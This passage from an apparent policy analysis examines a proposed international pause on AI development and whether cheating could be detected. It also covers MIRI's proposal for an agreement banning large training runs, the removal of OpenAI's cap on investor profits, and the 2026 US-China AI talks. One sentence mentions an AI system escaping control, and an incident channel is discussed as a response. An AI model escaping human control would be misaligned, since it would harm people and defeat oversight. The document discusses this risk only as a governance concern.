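Transferring just five points adds about ten months of cooperation. But the leader would have to deliver them after the pause, when the follower might no longer be able to punish it. If the follower expected the leader not to deliver, cooperation would again end in month 2.9.

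The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the governments' values without evidence and the dates change greatly with the danger of a race. If the governments believed a race was as dangerous as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, with its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught a cheat early on would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, and cooperation would become possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the pause would collapse almost at once.

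Gan also assumes that a government loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. The danger is therefore that the follower would use its temporary lead. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or limits on new chips.

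*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter version. The agreement would ban large training runs for as long as safety required, potentially for decades, and put large groups of chips in monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead it and could offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

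### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

OpenAI made the best-known promise to share an AI windfall. It was a nonprofit until March 2019, when it announced in *OpenAI LP* that it had set up a business that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the business. Like a sharing pact, the cap cost investors nothing unless the company succeeded on an enormous scale.

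OpenAI's cap on investor returns weakened before any investor reached it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. In September 2024, Reuters reported that a new funding round depended on OpenAI removing the cap. That December, OpenAI explained in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors.

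OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26 per cent of it. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

*Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and others, objected that an earlier version of the plan would remove safeguards meant to benefit the public. *The OpenAI Files*, a report from two watchdog groups that June, argued that lifting the cap would give investors wealth that OpenAI had promised to humanity.

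In some cases, the nonprofit does at least as well under the new arrangement. The table compares the nonprofit's part of whatever the company eventually pays out, assuming the caps had allowed investors $1 trillion in total. It leaves aside the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

| Total paid out | With the cap | With 26 per cent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
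| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit now gets more from an ordinary success and much less from a runaway one, although the extra shares would make up some of the difference. The public therefore lost insurance mainly against a runaway success, which is the outcome a sharing pact is meant to cover.

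OpenAI was legally obliged to keep to its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change. They let it go ahead after securing conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. The public, which the cap was meant to benefit, had no vote. A pact between rivals would be harder to rewrite, because the followers would have to agree.

The episode doesn't show what a company does after winning. OpenAI gave up the cap while it was still competing for money, so it may have been motivated less by reluctance to share a windfall it didn't yet have than by the disadvantage of being the only company promising to share one. Bova and colleagues' condition that every competitor sign would address Altman's objection, because no firm would then offer investors worse terms than its rivals.

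### What the current agreements require

Companies and governments made new promises in the autumn of 2026, but none of these promises commits anyone to sharing the gains from AI. September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for safety controls, audits and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary. President Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk damaging its reputation and perhaps angering the president.

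That same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) wrote that the talks would cover the technology's risks and benefits.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue the talks in Shenzhen the following week. Nothing Bessent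 described would limit either country's AI development, let inspectors into its data centres or commit it to pay the other anything.

An incident channel would help if an AI system escaped control or a cyberattack looked like an act of war. It wouldn't reveal a secret programme, since the country running it would have to report itself, so in Gan's terms it wouldn't raise the chance of catching a cheat. Regular meetings could still give the two governments a place to negotiate inspections later.

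Trade between the United States and China may matter more to a sharing pact, because a permanent leader would share its gains mainly to keep its trade. Bessent said the United States wanted to reduce its risks from China without cutting economic ties. The two countries have set up a Board of Trade to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Those goods equal about a thousandth of US national output, so losing the cuts would hardly deter a leader from breaking a promise.

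The Straits Times also reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that expects to win has less reason to make agreements that would protect it if it lost.
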